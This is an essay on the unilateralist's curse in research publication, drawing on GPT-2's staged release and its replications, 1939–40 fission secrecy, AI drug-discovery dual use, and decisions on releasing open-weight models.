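Deciding who should vote is also hard. Bostrom and his co-authors mostly consider a vote among the people able to act, and they point out that this vote is biased because it excludes people who could have learned to act but decided early on that it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers on whether to release a model would leave out everyone who had refused to do frontier development.

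The hardest case for their proposal is the lone dissenter who is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with his security clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history gives no clear support for conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually been for the best. But Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. They suggest, too, that Ellsberg could have considered how outsiders would probably have voted.

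This objection is much stronger for warnings than for dangerous methods, so a researcher might reasonably defer to colleagues about publishing a method but not about giving a warning. If Coxon was wrong about Anthropic, the company and his former colleagues could answer him, and readers could change their minds. An engineer who publishes a cheap way to train a model for hacking can't undo the mistake by publishing a correction.

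Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If ten people can each block the release of useful research, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, somebody will block it 65% of the time. A publication board that requires unanimous approval would therefore suppress a lot of useful research.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI chose a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps, smallest or weakest first, while watching for misuse. Larger versions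 followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence, partly through agreements with four universities. Researchers at Cornell hand-picked news stories written by GPT-2 and showed them to people. People found the stories credible about 66% of the time for the version released in May, and about 75% of the time for both the August version and the last and largest one. A follow-up study without hand-picking also found less difference between the two largest versions than between the May and August ones. So by the end of August OpenAI had already published most of what a propagandist would want, and withholding the last version can't have protected people much.

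Many researchers disliked this approach to releasing GPT-2. Clark (2024), who worked on the release, recalls in *Import AI 375* that people called it weird marketing and an offensive departure from academic norms. A critic argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI* that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary and would hold back research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

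Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, thought OpenAI was wrong and set out to copy the largest version. Google gave him free computing time, and he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, he said he would release his model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published a smaller copy, though still slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then.

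Leahy's main argument was that releasing the model might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He published the argument at length and asked readers to change his mind. Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI then talked to him for an hour, according to *the hacker learns to trust*, a forum post that quotes him extensively. He learned a lot from them but still wasn't convinced that he should hold the model back.

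Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He decided that GPT-2 mattered less than the habits researchers were forming. He thought someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones, without punishing anyone for a delay. He went along with the safety concerns about GPT-2, though he still stood by most of what he had said about the model.

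In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that he had tested his model badly and that it was much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-2, so he was giving up less than he had believed. It scored 109 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while GPT-2 scored 9 (lower is better). He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, but thought its faults were easy to fix and that others could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

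One commenter on the forum post thought Leahy had given in because important people made him feel valued, and added that withholding a weak model was only a gesture. The post's author replied that an hour with friendly people at a famous company hadn't changed Leahy's plan, which counts against the simplest version of that theory. But we can't tell from Leahy's good manners whether he would have withheld a model that worked.

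Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice that August. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues reproduced many of GPT-2's results with no previous experience of language modelling, using about $50,000 of computing time. They reasoned that if they could do it, a very large number of other people could too, so OpenAI's secrecy gave little protection. They also cited evidence that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so publishing one would help defenders.

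OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately, but the Brown students tried several times to get technical details from GPT-2's creators and failed. Nobody knows whether talking to OpenAI would have changed the students' minds. Their argument for release was stronger than Leahy's, because OpenAI had by then released the second-largest version itself. They brought the public release of a model the size of the full GPT-2 forward by less than three months.

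At least three groups had therefore trained a model of GPT-2's largest size, and one group's release was enough to end the restriction. This fits the first half of the theory, but the second half requires the release to have been harmful, and nobody has shown that it was. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were carrying it out. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. OpenAI was also judging its own decision, though it had good reason to report any serious misuse it found, since that would have justified the delay.

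Five years later, Clark wrote that everything OpenAI had warned about did happen, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI hadn't predicted: people churning out low-grade writing to make money. He also suspected that the staged release encouraged more people to copy GPT-2, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He had no way to test this, but the Brown students wrote in the title of their post that they replicated GPT-2 "Because You Can Too", which suggests he was at least partly right.

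OpenAI's caution seems to have been premature, and the students' release seems to have done little harm. These outcomes don't make either decision careless, since the evidence about misuse came afterwards. The students' more lasting contribution may have been the collection of web pages they built to train their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the collection nearly 500,000 times a month.

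### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus could split in two. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the result could be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share results on this question privately instead of publishing them. Enrico Fermi, who was studying the question at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" to the proposal.

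Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Fermi came to cooperate anyway. In March, he and Szilard discussed with Edward Teller whether to publish Columbia's finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but the other two disagreed, and he said he would abide by the majority. He then asked the journal to delay the papers, though the vote secured cooperation only from the people who took part in it.

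Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was doing the same experiments. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to Joliot on 2 February that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. Weart describes a much more tentative letter, in which Szilard said that physicists in New York were considering whether to restrict publication and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard's didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

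Szilard's circle made a proper request on 31 March. Leading British physicists agreed to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work. Joliot refused within days. He believed in open science and expected that somebody would break the agreement. His team also feared that being beaten to discoveries would cost it the money to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. And a news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.)

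On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits it with prompting official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Columbia had a result similar to Joliot's, but it held its papers back until it heard from him, and published them after he refused. This weakens the argument, which he could have made, that somebody else would publish anyway. He could also spoil an agreement that nearly everyone else had accepted, so his case involves the veto problem as well as the publication problem. He had heard about the plan late, from people he had little reason to think could deliver it, and he had a lot to lose by waiting. His error, if it was one, therefore wasn't a random misjudgement of the kind in the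 model.

Szilard then persuaded authors one at a time. He withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and a colleague at Princeton held back one that suggested a route to plutonium. Fermi had a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually told him to keep it secret. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water instead of carbon, but they never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

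In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. A physicist at Princeton had noticed it, but his paper was already secret. Researchers who judge alone can therefore miss a danger that depends on results they aren't allowed to see.

The protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, get a review system accepted. Journal editors sent uranium papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee he chaired, which decided whether they should appear. The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful. Breit promised that authors would eventually get public credit, with the original dates on their papers. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since the loss would hurt them more than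 it would hurt famous physicists.

The war helped Breit, an advantage that the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974 did not have. It also helped that a few journals handled nearly all the important papers. Today an AI researcher can post a paper online in an afternoon, so a committee of editors would have much less control. Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

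### A danger the researchers hadn't considered

Szilard and Joliot knew what they were disagreeing about, but researchers can also fail to consider misuse at all. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, to talk about how others might misuse its technology. The team had spent decades using computers to improve people's health, and wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us" (quoted in King's College London's *artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*).

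They published the paper because they concluded that their field needed a wake-up call. Their account fits Do and colleagues' finding that computer scientists rarely looked for harmful consequences unprompted.

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone tries to estimate the harm. If nobody in a field has thought of the harm, everyone makes the same mistake, and neither a vote nor a conversation among colleagues would reveal it. In this case, the researchers considered the harm only after a question from people who worked on weapons instead of medicines. A researcher who wants a second opinion on a release therefore needs at least one from outside the field.

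### Who can still publish alone

Frontier companies publish much less than OpenAI did in 2019, which is why Zarkesh gave so much attention to OpenAI's 2026 disclosure of how well its models predict text. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold back their strongest models, the ones that alarmed Mills's sources. Even when they release a model, these companies mostly run it on their own computers, so they can add safeguards later or withdraw it. Many people usually take part in the decision to release a model, and no single researcher can make it.

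Those who decide alone whether to release their work are now mainly academics and open-weight developers, who publish trained models for anyone to download and run. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Other developers could use both without asking permission, and DeepSeek could not take either back.

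In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It was still less capable than o3, a model OpenAI already offered to customers, and added little to what other open models could do. This is much better evidence than OpenAI had in February 2019, when it had only imagined most of the misuses it warned about.

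Comparing a model with those already available is sensible, because a release that adds nothing does no extra harm. But this comparison makes each developer's decision depend on the least cautious earlier release. If one company misjudges a release, the next can truthfully say that its own slightly stronger model adds little risk, and so can the one after that. A series of such releases could make the available models much more dangerous without any company approving a large increase in risk.

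Withholding a model also works only if nobody leaks it. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Everyone who can copy a model, including outside testers, counts towards n in the formula. Developers who want more people to check a model therefore have to trust more people with it.

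*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers could then report bad news without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, so the board would do more to keep testers honest than to reduce the unilateralist's curse.

A model that a company withholds also gets cheaper for others to make. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost the Brown students' $50,000 in a little over eight years. The rate may not hold for much larger models, but withholding one probably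 gives people years to prepare defences rather than permanent safety.

Company secrecy also makes an academic's decision harder. Suppose a doctoral student discovers a much cheaper way to train models. If the frontier companies already know it, publishing will mostly help everyone else catch up, but if they don't, it will also speed up the companies. The student can't tell from the companies' silence whether they know the method. In the theory of the unilateralist's curse, silence suggests that others saw a danger, but companies also keep quiet to protect their profits.

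After GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication channels between organisations, because OpenAI hadn't known how close other laboratories were to building something similar. Most of the machine learning researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed that year favoured some review before publishing potentially harmful work. Without a regular channel, a student has to find people to ask. Leahy found some in about a week, but Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't announced his plan publicly.
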